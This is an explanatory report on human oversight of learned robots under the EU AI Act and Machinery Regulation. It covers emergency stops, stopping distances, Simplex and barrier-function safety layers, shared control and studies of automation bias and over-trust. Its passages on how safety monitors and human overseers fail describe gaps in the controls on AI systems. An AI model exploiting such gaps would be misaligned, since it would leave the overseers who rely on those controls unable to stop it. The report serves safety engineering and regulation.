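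Another clause covers the "reaction timeframe". The near miss described earlier shows why this matters. The arm moved at 0.25 m/s, which left the overseer about 1.8 seconds to press the button. If an arm starts at the same distance, about 0.48 m, but moves at speed v and slows down evenly, the time available is

t = 0.48/v − 0.13/2 − 0.02 seconds

where 0.13 seconds is the braking time and 0.02 seconds is the delay before braking starts. At 1 m/s, with the same braking time, this gives only 0.4 seconds, in which the overseer would have to notice the movement, recognise the danger and reach the button. The provider can also work backwards. If trials show that overseers need 1.5 seconds, the arm may move at no more than about 0.3 m/s for the stop button to count as protection in this situation.

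The draft also has a clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The contents list gives only the clause's subject, not what a provider must do instead, but including the clause suggests that the drafters do not expect a person to be able to interrupt every high-risk system in time. Other clauses cover overload, which could arise if three robots raise alarms at once, and conflict, which could arise if a floor worker restarts an arm that the remote supervisor has stopped. The draft also covers testing for automation bias and limits on the risk that may remain when a provider leaves a measure to the deployer. Those limits could make it harder for providers to tell deployers to watch carefully instead of designing the system well.

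Germany's public enquiry closed in October, and no result was public by early December. BSI's page for British comments lists four comments. CEN and CENELEC explained that, under the fast-track procedure, the committee addresses comments in the next version of the standard if the enquiry is positive. If that procedure covers this draft and the enquiry is positive, a robot maker who objected to the clause on infeasible intervention might have to work with it unchanged in the first edition.

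### Three people around the warehouse robot

Under the coming machinery rules, the duty to make oversight possible will apply to the high-risk AI system, which in the warehouse is the person detector. The detector outputs "person" or "no person", and overriding it usually means stopping the arm when the detector reports "no person". Read literally, the override ability in Article 14(4)(d) would also let someone keep the arm moving when the detector reports a person. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" allow the provider to restrict this, for instance to a technician running the arm at very low speed.

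The firm might assign oversight to both a floor worker in the aisle and a remote supervisor who watches ten robots from a control room. If the Commission carries the five abilities over unchanged, the two will need different things from the maker.

| Ability | Floor worker | Remote supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | Knows that the detector often misses kneeling people, and sees the arm directly | Sees camera images and detector scores, and can notice that misses are increasing |
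| (b) Stay aware of over-reliance | Practises with a dummy that the detector ignores | Practises with recorded misses mixed into ordinary video |
| (c) Interpret the output | Knows that an unlit red lamp does not prove the aisle is empty | Can compare the person score with the image |
| (d) Disregard or override | Pauses the robot before anyone kneels | Takes a robot out of service |
| (e) Stop | Presses the red button | Sends a stop command over the network |

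The floor worker sees only one aisle but can react faster than the remote supervisor, who can recognise a pattern across ten robots but is slowed by network delay. If the video arrives 0.4 seconds late and the stop command takes another 0.1 seconds, the supervisor has only 1.3 of the 1.8 seconds left to react, and may be looking at another robot. It therefore makes sense to rely on the floor worker for sudden dangers and on the supervisor for slow ones, such as a detector that gets worse as its cameras collect dust.

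The floor worker may also help run the process, for example by telling the robot which of two blue boxes to fetch. Baum and Laux warn that someone who helps run a process may lack the critical distance to oversee it. A worker with a quota to meet has a reason not to stop the robot. Among other remedies, Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at another level. The remote supervisor or a safety engineer could review the stops and near misses without being responsible for the number of boxes moved.

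The bystander is the colleague who kneels to cut open a carton. Paragraph 2 aims to protect people like this colleague, but the abilities in paragraph 4 are only for people assigned to oversight, and nobody has assigned the colleague. The colleague may have had no training on the robot and is looking at the carton. They can still press an emergency-stop button within reach, since machinery law requires these buttons to be visible and quickly accessible. But a provider who relies on the bystander to notice the arm has not provided oversight in the sense of Article 14.

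### Whether Article 14 forbids robots that are too fast

Article 14(1) requires effective oversight while a high-risk system is in use, and Article 14(4) describes overseers who can override the system and stop it. One could argue that Article 14 therefore forbids a robot whose arm can reach someone in 0.4 seconds, because no interface can make a person react fast enough to prevent the injury. On this reading, no high-risk system that causes harm this quickly could ever comply.

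Critics of the Act have raised a similar problem for AI agents. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes a concern that human oversight may be "fundamentally incompatible" with systems designed to act independently. *Regulating AI Agents* objects that paragraph 4 assumes both that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that its actions can technically be halted or reversed. Buscemi and colleagues propose checking that a human operator can take control "at any time during operation", a test that would be hard for a fast robot to pass.

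The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify all five abilities, so the Act does not require every overseer to be able to stop every movement. Paragraph 3 supports this reading because it adapts oversight to the system's "level of autonomy", which would make little sense if the Act banned high-risk systems that act faster than people. Such a ban would also reduce safety by prohibiting the person detector, which is useful precisely because it can stop the arm faster than a person could.

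However, the words "as appropriate and proportionate" appear in paragraph 4 and do not qualify the duty in paragraph 1 to allow effective oversight. A provider may therefore adjust what overseers can do but must still enable them to oversee the system effectively. Proportionality can also require stronger measures, as when a faster and stronger robot arm poses more risk.

Article 14 is better read as permitting fast robots if people can oversee them on a slower timescale and automatic protection covers the hazards that are too fast for a person to stop. An overseer can refuse to start a robot with a dirty camera, stop it between picks, or take it out of service after two near misses. The provider needs a speed limit, a fence or a reliable automatic stop to protect against a blow that lands in 0.4 seconds, and should not list the overseer as a safeguard against it.

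It is less clear whether limits set in advance could count as oversight on their own. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that such limits can be compatible with Article 14, and matches features of a system that uses them to the measures in paragraph 4. But paragraph 1 requires oversight of high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use", and Baum and Laux's own definition of an overseer includes being in a position to monitor operations consciously and intervene. A manager who sets the arm's top speed once and never looks at the robot again would not meet that definition. One who checks the near misses every week and lowers the limit when they increase has a much better claim to be overseeing the robot. If only the maker can change the limit, however, it is part of the robot's design, and the warehouse firm still needs another way to oversee the robot.

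## Overriding, correcting and stopping a learned robot

Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" or interrupt the system. This duty applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, and a counterpart for warehouse robots is due by August 2028. The Machinery Regulation's rules on stopping apply sooner, to most machinery from 20 January 2027. An additional rule on correction applies to self-evolving machinery from the same day.

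### Four ways to intervene

The Act does not define these words. The draft standard prEN 18229-3 has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and a fourth on "safe state transition", according to DIN's contents list. In their ordinary meaning, the four interventions look like this in the warehouse:

| Intervention | What the person does | Warehouse example | Main limit |
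|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Does not act on the output | A worker pauses the arm although the detector reports "no person" | The output may already have moved the arm |
| Override | Replaces the output with their own choice | An operator steers the gripper to the other blue box | The person needs time and suitable controls |
| Reverse | Undoes what the output caused | An operator makes the robot put a wrong box back | Nobody can undo a broken wrist |
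| Interrupt | Halts the system | A worker presses the red button | The robot may stop in a dangerous position |

The first three suit software that gives advice. An official can ignore a proposed welfare payment, enter a different one, or correct a wrong one the next month. A learned policy's commands reach the robot's motors within a fraction of a second, so a person can disregard a command only if the provider has built in a pause before the movement, for instance by making the robot display its next pick and wait.

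Reversal is the hardest of these powers to apply to robots. An operator can send the arm back the way it came, but this undoes the robot's action only if nothing else has changed. It can return a box from the wrong conveyor, but it can't repair broken glass or a surgical robot's cut. Article 14(4) requires oversight measures only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the provider of a surgical robot may leave out a reverse function for cuts. The surgeon then needs a better chance to step in beforehand, such as by reviewing and approving the planned cut.

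If a robot arm stops with a worker's hand trapped against a shelf and its brakes lock, the emergency stop can make things worse by keeping the hand trapped. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop, where necessary, to trigger "certain safeguard movements" or allow someone to trigger them. In this case, the gripper could back away by a few centimetres, although that movement could injure someone who has meanwhile stepped behind the arm.

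### What happens to the power when a robot stops

An emergency stop stays in force until someone deliberately releases the button, and releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one. The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1 (revised in 2025), covers emergency stops, automatic protective stops, normal stops and software limits on movement, according to iTeh's *Robotics — Safety requirements*.

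A table in the Slovak edition, *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), matches the standard's clauses to the legal requirements on stopping. The table uses the headings of the 2006 directive, which mention failure of the power supply but not of the network connection. The Machinery Regulation covers both, so makers should not assume that the standard settles what a robot must do when it loses contact with its remote supervisor.

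Engineers also sort stops by what happens to the power. EN 60204-1, a standard on the electrical equipment of machines, has three categories:

| Stop category | Power to the motors | Wheeled warehouse robot | Balancing humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | The brakes lock, and the gripper keeps the box only if it can hold without power | Falls over |
| 1 | Cut once the robot has stopped | The arm slows down under control, then the brakes lock | Falls over after stopping, unless it has sat down or reached a support |
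| 2 | Stays on | The arm holds its position under power | Stands and keeps its balance |

A Category 0 stop is the simplest to make reliable because it cuts the power with a switch that does not depend on software. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) cite a conventional emergency stop from Siemens, their employer, that fails dangerously about seven times per billion hours. Its final component is a pair of switches that disconnect the motors. A walking humanoid cannot use these switches because it would fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. The humanoid's safe state is standing upright, which requires power, working sensors and a functioning balance controller.

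Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this kind of stop to category 1, but it seems closer to category 2, since the power stays on after the robot has stopped. The difference matters because the usual standards allow only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops.

The Machinery Regulation is more flexible. After a normal stop, the machine must cut power to the motors concerned, but in an "operational stop" it may leave the power on if it monitors and maintains the stop. An emergency stop must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", which would rule out a stop that makes a humanoid fall on someone. These stopping rules do not apply to the travelling function of mobile machinery, so a maker could argue that they cover a humanoid's arms but not its legs while it walks.

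Under a separate rule, nothing the machine is holding may fall if the power supply fails. The sample instructions for the warehouse robot tell workers not to cut the power while a box is in the air, but this warning would not be enough. The maker needs a gripper that stays closed without power, for example with a spring, and brakes that lock by themselves. A humanoid might need a reserve battery that lasts long enough for the robot to kneel.

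### Testing a humanoid's stop

Ding and colleagues built a work cell for a Unitree G1 humanoid, which carried small cubes between two stations in a 3 by 1.5 metre area. A light curtain, which is a row of light beams, guarded the open side. When a person interrupted the beams by walking through, a conventional safety controller sent the robot a stop command over a wireless link. They could use established methods to evaluate everything up to that command, but not the robot's own reaction, because nobody had determined how often its balance controller fails.

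The researchers interrupted the wireless link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. However, 12 trials without a fall are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%, by the same calculation as for the dropped boxes.

Such a robot may lose its balance if it brakes too sharply, so a harder stop is not always safer. If the command comes while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still, so its stopping time depends on when someone presses the button. Under the Machinery Regulation, nothing may impede a stop, but finishing a step to avoid a fall could reasonably count as one of the permitted safeguard movements.

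Standards for robots that need power to stay balanced are still in development. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, pointed out that most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable without power. According to BSI, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot that moves around. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which could become unstable without power. It will not cover humanoids in homes. ISO lists the standard as a committee draft, and DIN lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard.

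### How much distance a stop requires

A stop protects someone only if the robot comes to rest before the two meet. Safety engineers calculate the distance this takes by adding up how far the person and the robot can travel in the meantime:

S = v_p × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + b + C + Z

Here v_p is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is the time until the robot begins to brake, t_s is its stopping time, and b is its braking distance. C allows for how far a person can reach past a sensor before it reacts, and Z allows for measurement errors.

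Suppose a person walks towards the warehouse robot at 1.6 m/s, the usual value in the standards, while the robot drives towards them at 1 m/s. The robot needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop, and C and Z are zero.

- **Automatic detection after 0.1 seconds:** 1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 m
- **A person presses the button after 1.5 seconds:** 1.6 × 1.9 + 1 × 1.5 + 0.2 = 4.74 m

The brakes are the same in both cases, so the extra 3.64 metres come entirely from the 1.4 seconds the person loses in noticing the danger and reaching the button. Each further tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres. The video and stop command together add half a second for the remote supervisor, which raises the distance to about 6 metres. Few warehouse aisles offer a clear view over such distances, which is a good reason for the Machinery Regulation's rule that emergency stops must back up other safeguards, not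 replace them.

The 1.1-metre figure for automatic stopping applies only if the detector works. If it misses a kneeling person, only the button can stop the robot. The overseer then needs 1.7 metres instead of 4.74, because a kneeling person is not walking towards the robot.

A robot that stops slowly also needs more space around it. Ding and colleagues estimated that the humanoid could take up to about 1.1 seconds to come to a standstill after someone crossed the light curtain. A person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 metres in that time, more than the depth of the cell. The curtain would have to be at least that far from anything dangerous, and further if the robot could walk towards it.

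### Controllers that limit the learned policy

Because people react slowly, robot builders prefer to prevent dangerous movements automatically. One approach is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed in the 1990s. It has three parts:

1. A complex controller, here the learned policy, does the work.
2. A simple backup controller, which engineers can check in full, can bring the robot to a safe state.
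3. A switch checks each command before the robot carries it out. If the backup could no longer keep the robot safe afterwards, the switch hands control to the backup.

Suppose the arm moves at 1 m/s, needs 0.2 metres to brake, and is 0.3 metres from the edge of its permitted area. At 20 commands a second, it moves 5 centimetres per command. The switch can allow two more commands and must then brake the arm. This calculation doesn't depend on why the policy's commands would take the arm out of the area, so the switch works just as well with a policy that nobody can interpret.

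A control barrier function intervenes more gently. Engineers define a function h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. They then permit only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

where dh/dt is how fast h changes and γ is a positive constant. The closer the robot is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach it. If the policy's command breaks the rule, the program replaces it with the nearest command that does not.

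For the warehouse arm, h could be the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5 metres. With γ at 2 per second, the arm's maximum speed towards a stationary person is 1 m/s at a distance of 1 metre, 0.4 m/s at 0.7 metres, and zero at 0.5 metres. If the policy commands 0.8 m/s towards the person at 0.7 metres, the arm moves at 0.4 m/s.

The mathematics guarantees that the robot never crosses the limit, but only if a permitted command always exists. If a person a metre away walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the inequality requires the arm to retreat at 0.6 m/s, which it cannot do if there is a shelf behind it. Both approaches also depend on the person detector to locate people.

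The Machinery Regulation fits these methods well. From January 2027, control systems must not let self-evolving machinery act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A movement space is easy to express as an inequality, but a task such as "pick only closed boxes" is hard to express this way. The Regulation also prohibits changes to settings or rules, including during a learning phase, if they could lead to hazardous situations. Values such as the half-metre limit should therefore be kept where neither the policy's learning nor an operator's retraining can change them.

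The Simplex idea is hard to apply to a humanoid because no simple calculation shows whether the robot can still stop without falling. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to estimate this. They recorded a Unitree G1 as it picked up an object, carried it and put it down. In simulation, they triggered a stop at many points in these recordings and noted whether the robot reached a stable stance without falling or hitting anything. Most of the dangerous moments came while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. The network can trigger a stop when its estimate falls below a chosen threshold.

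In five new runs of the real robot, the network detected 94.1% of the moments when, according to simulation, a stop would have failed. It also raised a false alarm at 30% of the moments when a stop would have succeeded. In a simulation with more friction between the feet and the floor, it detected only 74.7% of the dangerous moments, because the robot tripped in ways that had not occurred in training.

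Sun and colleagues suggest that recognising more than 99% of dangerous moments would satisfy SIL 2, an industrial safety level. This is doubtful because, for a function in continuous use, SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, which a percentage of moments cannot show. The setting that exceeded 99% also raised false alarms at 38% of the safe moments. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the network, wrote a few months later that such a monitor can reduce the risk but does not by itself provide an argument for certification. Engineers also trained the backup controller and the monitor, unlike in the original Simplex design, so they cannot check either in full.

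### What a remote supervisor may do

Stopping or limiting a robot leaves the box where it is, so somebody still has to finish the job. The remote supervisor cannot do so by steering the gripper to a different box, because under the Machinery Regulation the supervisory function may "only allow" stopping the machine, starting it or moving it to safety.

A maker who wants to offer remote steering therefore needs a separate remote-control mode with its own safeguards. For instance, remote-controlled mobile machinery must stop automatically if the driver loses control or an expected signal does not arrive in time. The robot must also keep performing its safety functions when the supervisor gives the orders, so a remote command to start must not override the person detector.

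One badly drafted sentence in the Regulation permits the supervisor's actions, including stopping the robot, only when the machine's protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the machine. Read literally, a supervisor whose video has failed would not be allowed to stop the robot, just when a stop is most sensible. The condition makes more sense if it applies only to starting and moving, particularly since other provisions require that nothing impede a stop. The robot may not operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

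### Sharing control with the policy

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot directly, usually with a joystick, and the policy does nothing. In shared control, the robot combines both commands:

a = α × a_policy + (1 − α) × a_person

If α is 1, the policy has full control, and if it is 0, the person does. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared three ways of setting α while a person moves the joystick:

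- **Takeover:** α is 0, so the person has full control.
- **Equal blending:** α is 0.5.
- **Agreement-based blending:** α depends on the angle θ between the two commands, with α = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 cos θ)). The policy has almost full control if both point the same way, half if they are at right angles, and almost none if they are opposed.

Fourteen people tried these methods in simulation, and 13 of them also tried them on a real robot arm. With the arm, they stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup while watching through a webcam. The researchers chose tasks that the policy could rarely do alone.

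| Method | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Share of time the person steered the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 34.5% | 100% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 44% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 45% |
| Agreement-based blending | 75.0% | 67.2% | 43% |

On the real arm, the person and the policy together did much better than either alone, and participants found all three shared methods less tiring than teleoperation. In simulation, equal blending was no better than teleoperation, probably because one task required people to steer against the policy for a long time. If the policy commands 10 cm/s to the left and the person commands 10 cm/s to the right, equal blending keeps the arm still.

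Agreement-based blending solves that problem, but its formula compares only directions, not speeds. If the arm is heading towards the right box too fast and the operator pushes gently in the same direction to slow it down, α is 0.998 and the operator has almost no effect. Zhou and colleagues also warn that blending two good paths can produce a bad one. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the operator steers right, the arm may run into it.

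Takeover is the only one of the three that clearly counts as an "override", because the person's choice fully replaces the policy's. But the policy resumes control as soon as the person lets go of the joystick. Many industrial controls instead stop the machine when the operator lets go, and someone who drops the joystick in alarm would expect the robot to stop too. A commercial robot should therefore wait for the operator to press a separate button before the policy resumes control.

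A second study, *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), tested a robot that asks people to take over. Seventeen novices used their voice and a joystick to tidy a table in five steps, such as opening a drawer and putting a pen into a cup. The policy reached for objects by itself and handed over control just before the gripper opened or closed, when it was most likely to fail. On average, people completed 91.3% of the steps this way, compared with 96.3% using only a joystick. With only their spoken instructions, the policy completed 13.7%.

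The shared method took 325 seconds, slightly longer than the joystick's 306, but people had to act during only 56.5% of that time. They found it less demanding but trusted it less. The study measured finished steps and effort rather than dangerous movements, so it does not show that shared control makes a robot safer.

*Assistron* does not simply average the two commands. It treats the person's command u as evidence about which movement a the person wants:

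p(a | u) ∝ p(u | a) × p(a)

The term p(a) is the probability that the policy would choose the movement on its own, and p(u | a) is how well the person's command fits that movement. This method produced shorter paths than averaging did. But a movement that the policy would almost never choose remains unlikely even when the person asks for it. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the robot switch to pure teleoperation in such cases. An overseer who steers the arm away from a colleague needs this switch, because the policy may never have learned to avoid people.

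Some people prefer full control even when shared control works well. Zhou and colleagues also tested their methods with a man who had quadriplegia and a lot of experience using robot arms. On the real arm, he finished 15.5% faster with shared control and succeeded just as often, but he found it more tiring and ranked teleoperation first.

### Corrections in words

People can correct a robot by speech without learning to use a joystick. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), people corrected a robot with sentences such as "grasp the cup a little bit more to the left", and the system turned these into changes to its program. Another correction was to close the gripper slowly so that a baseball would not slip. People noticed problems that an AI model could hardly detect from the camera images, such as a faulty distance measurement that made the gripper release an object too high above the table.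 The robot could reuse the skills it learned, and once it had built up a collection of them, it needed fewer corrections and succeeded just as often.

Spoken corrections are too slow for emergencies. If a correction takes a second and a half to say, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels almost 40 centimetres before the robot can begin to interpret it. The robot may also misunderstand what was said. A maker should therefore provide a stop button to prevent injuries and use speech only for adjustments such as improving a grasp.

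A more direct method is to insert a movement into the policy's sequence of actions. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a movement at 0.5 m/s when the robot had misunderstood its instruction. The policy then continues as if it had generated the movement itself. As with shared control, the person influences the policy's actions without fully replacing them.

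### Learning from interventions

A correction is more valuable if the robot doesn't need it again. HG-DAgger, a method from 2019, turns human takeovers into training data. A person watches the policy run and takes over when they think it necessary. The program records what the person does until they hand back control, adds the recording to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats the process. The takeovers begin in situations missing from the original demonstrations and show the robot how to recover from them.

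Newer methods allow for imperfect corrections. *BEE* (2026) relies on the observation that human corrections are consistent in some respects and vary in others. For example, when people help a robot insert a plug, they may all choose the same height but approach from different sides. The method keeps the robot close to the human example where people agree and lets it find its own solution by trial and error where they differ. Across three real tasks and one simulated task, it succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods with the same amount of data. It also needed the fewest interventions on the real tasks.

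A takeover shows a robot a better movement, while an emergency stop shows it at most that something was wrong. People also correct only the mistakes they notice. If the person detector misses kneeling people when the arm is far away, nobody steps in, and the training data will not include the problem.

Retraining can also spoil a skill that used to work. A policy that has learned from 50 corrections to grip crushed boxes more gently may start to drop heavy ones. The maker therefore has to test the new skill, repeat the old tests, and keep the previous version to fall back on.

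The last point may be a legal duty. From January 2027, it must be possible "at all times to correct" self-evolving machinery "in order to maintain its inherent safety". The Regulation doesn't explain this requirement. It could mean that a person must be able to correct each movement while the robot is working, or correct what the robot has learned. The words "at all times" support the first reading, while "inherent safety" supports the second, because the Regulation elsewhere uses "inherently safe" for a machine's design. A maker can satisfy both by providing a takeover control and a way to restore an earlier version of the policy.

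### When retraining requires a new assessment

A robot that has learned from corrections is no longer quite the robot that the maker assessed. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, it needs a new assessment if the change is a "substantial modification". This is a change, physical or digital, that meets all of these conditions:

- It takes place after the machine has gone on sale or into service.
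- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes further protection necessary. This must be either a guard or protective device that requires a change to the safety control system, or a measure to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. Most retraining of the warehouse robot will not be such a change. If the firm uses a "learn from corrections" function that the manufacturer built in and assessed, the manufacturer planned the change. If the firm retrains the picking policy another way and the arm becomes more erratic, the risk may rise, but the existing speed limit and protective stop may still be enough.

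By contrast, the change is substantial if the firm teaches the robot to handle sheets of glass and now needs a light curtain to keep people away from splinters, because the light curtain has to send its signal to the safety controller. If a fixed fence were enough, the safety controller could stay as it was, and the change would apparently not be substantial, although the hazard is the same. Retraining the person detector is riskier for the firm. If the new version misses more people and the robot needs an additional scanner, the firm becomes the manufacturer. It may then need a notified body if the detector counts as self-evolving.

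A distributor that retrains robots before selling them has less freedom than the warehouse firm, because it counts as the manufacturer as soon as the change "might" affect compliance. By contrast, people who retrain their own household robot for their own use never take on the manufacturer's duties, so a family that teaches its humanoid to carry boiling water does not have to assess the result.

The Regulation does not specify how precisely the maker must describe a planned change. If "the robot may learn from its users" were enough, no retraining would ever count as a substantial modification. A convincing plan would state which parts of the robot may change, who may supply corrections, which limits stay fixed, and which tests each new version must pass. For example, the maker could allow only the picking policy to learn, keep the detector and safety controller unchanged, and require each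 new version to complete 3,000 test picks with no more than a set number of drops.

The AI Act defines "substantial modification" differently. Under Article 3(23), a change that the provider did not plan in the initial conformity assessment is substantial if it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose, even if it does not require a new guard. If a hospital retrains a surgical robot's policy and its accuracy falls below the required level, that alone could make the hospital the provider. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the provider specified them in advance and documented them.

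The difference between the two definitions of "substantial modification" will start to matter for logging in August 2028. The European Union's July amendment requires the Commission to reflect the Act's logging rules in machinery law, and Article 12 of the Act requires logs that help identify substantial modifications. Unless the Commission specifies which definition it means, the maker of a person detector will not know whether the log must reveal every change that affects compliance or only changes that require a new protective device.

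## Whether people can oversee robots effectively

Article 14 of the AI Act assumes that a person with suitable controls can prevent harm that a machine would otherwise cause. It applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, and a counterpart for warehouse robots is due by August 2028. Research on how people supervise machines gives this assumption mixed support, and much of that research was done on screens and in simulators.

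### The argument behind Article 14

Written out in steps, the argument for human oversight is:

1. When a robot is about to cause harm, the overseer notices.
2. The overseer understands what is wrong and what would help.
3. The overseer has the time and power to act.
4. The overseer is willing to act.
5. The overseer therefore prevents the harm.

Oversight fails if any of the first four steps fails. If each step succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones succeed, the overseer prevents only about 66% (0.9⁴) of the harm.

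Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that an effective overseer must meet:

| Condition | Meaning | How a warehouse overseer could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can make a real difference to the system or its effects | The stop button is ten metres away |
| Epistemic access | Knows enough about the situation and the options | A shelf hides the kneeling colleague |
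| Self-control | Can pay attention, decide and follow through | Six uneventful hours have dulled the overseer's attention |
| Fitting intentions | Wants to reduce the risk | The overseer's bonus depends on boxes moved |

The first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so on this account every effective overseer is morally responsible. An overseer with a broken stop button has only a "pseudo-option" and no causal power. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough.

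### Noticing the problem

Working beside a robot can make people less observant. An editorial, *Human factors and cognitive ergonomics in advanced industrial human-robot interaction*, summarises an experiment by Cymek and colleagues in which people inspecting products with a robot partner found fewer defects on average than people working alone. *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies* studied real production work and found that five of 15 people working with collaborative robots had trouble perceiving key elements of their situation. Both studies concern people who share a task with a robot. An overseer, who has less to do, may find it even harder to stay alert.

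Other evidence from physical robots is more encouraging. In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator watched a learned policy attempt three tasks, such as threading a nut, and took over when it failed. Together, the operator and the policy completed 98% of 1,009 attempts, although the policy's own success rate was low at first. The operator could not correct some failures, such as an object falling off the table.

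That operator saw the robot fail often and expected it to. A reliable robot is harder to supervise because the overseer has so little to do. In *Recova* (2026), people took over in seven of eight attempts during the first round of training on one task and in none of seven by the fourth. An overseer who joined after the fourth round might wait days to see a failure.

A reliable machine also encourages automation bias. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to pay attention to other things when a system nearly always works. After a long period without bad consequences, this can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

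People supervising an automated vehicle may not be paying attention when they need to intervene. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the safety driver had been looking at a phone and looked up only about a second before. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and other researchers also found that drivers took longer to resume control if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Most research on such takeovers has been done in driving simulators.

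Gradual deterioration can be harder to notice than a sudden failure. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked. This was a laboratory task, and 38% of the participants were still in training. But a remote supervisor faces a similar problem when a robot's person detector slowly gets worse as dust collects on its cameras.

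### Over-trust in robots

An overseer may see what a robot is doing and still misjudge it. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues define over-trust as underestimating how likely a robot's recommendation is to be wrong, how much harm it could cause, or both.

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the best-known experiment on over-trust. Paul Robinette and other researchers had an "Emergency Guide Robot" lead volunteers to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove around in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building rather than the marked one they had entered through.

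All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly minutes earlier. Across that experiment and smaller follow-ups, only three of 42 people left by the marked exit, Robinette told Research & Development World. People questioned the robot only if it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

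The result may overstate how much people trust robots. Most of the volunteers were students, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered, such as politeness, a belief that following was part of the experiment, and a suspicion that the fire was not real. Unlike overseers, the volunteers also had no stop button and no instructions to look for the robot's mistakes.

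Few researchers have repeated the experiment in a real building, because a convincing false emergency is hard to stage safely and get past an ethics board. Later work has mostly used simulations or other tasks. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested 135 people, who decided whether images in a simulated drone mission showed enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people changed their answer 58.3% of the time and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, which implies that they gave up roughly half of their correct answers.

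Whether the robot was in the room or projected made no difference to how often participants changed their minds, which is some reason to take evidence from screens seriously. But each image appeared for less than a second, so participants had good reason to doubt their memory. A floor worker who can plainly see a colleague in front of the robot's arm has much less reason to defer to a detector.

Other experiments found less deference. In *Perception is Only Real When Shared*, people played a game with a humanoid robot in which they could pick a visible brick of the highest possible value. When the robot indicated a hidden brick instead, about 30% took the hidden one, perhaps out of kindness. In a military field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, participants often questioned a robot's ethical advice, and none described following it blindly. Over-trust therefore seems to depend heavily on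 the situation, and is most likely when people are uncertain or in a hurry, as an overseer with two seconds to decide often is on both counts.

### Whether explanations help

Having a robot explain itself may not remedy over-trust, because explanations can also make people more compliant. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested a guide robot in a simulated building where the crowd went a different way from the robot. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions.

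Explanations of robot failures can also be wrong. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tested a monitor on a physical robot. The monitor warns of a failure and adds a note about the cause. On a stove task, the note identified the right failure in only three of the eight cases the researchers could score. The main error was confusing a lid the robot had never grasped with one it had grasped but not put in place. An overseer who believed the note might look for the lid in the wrong spot.

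Asking people to think before they see the machine's answer may not help either. In the study that Neely describes, physicians who formed their own opinion first did no better overall. Once the AI had become completely unreliable, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first.

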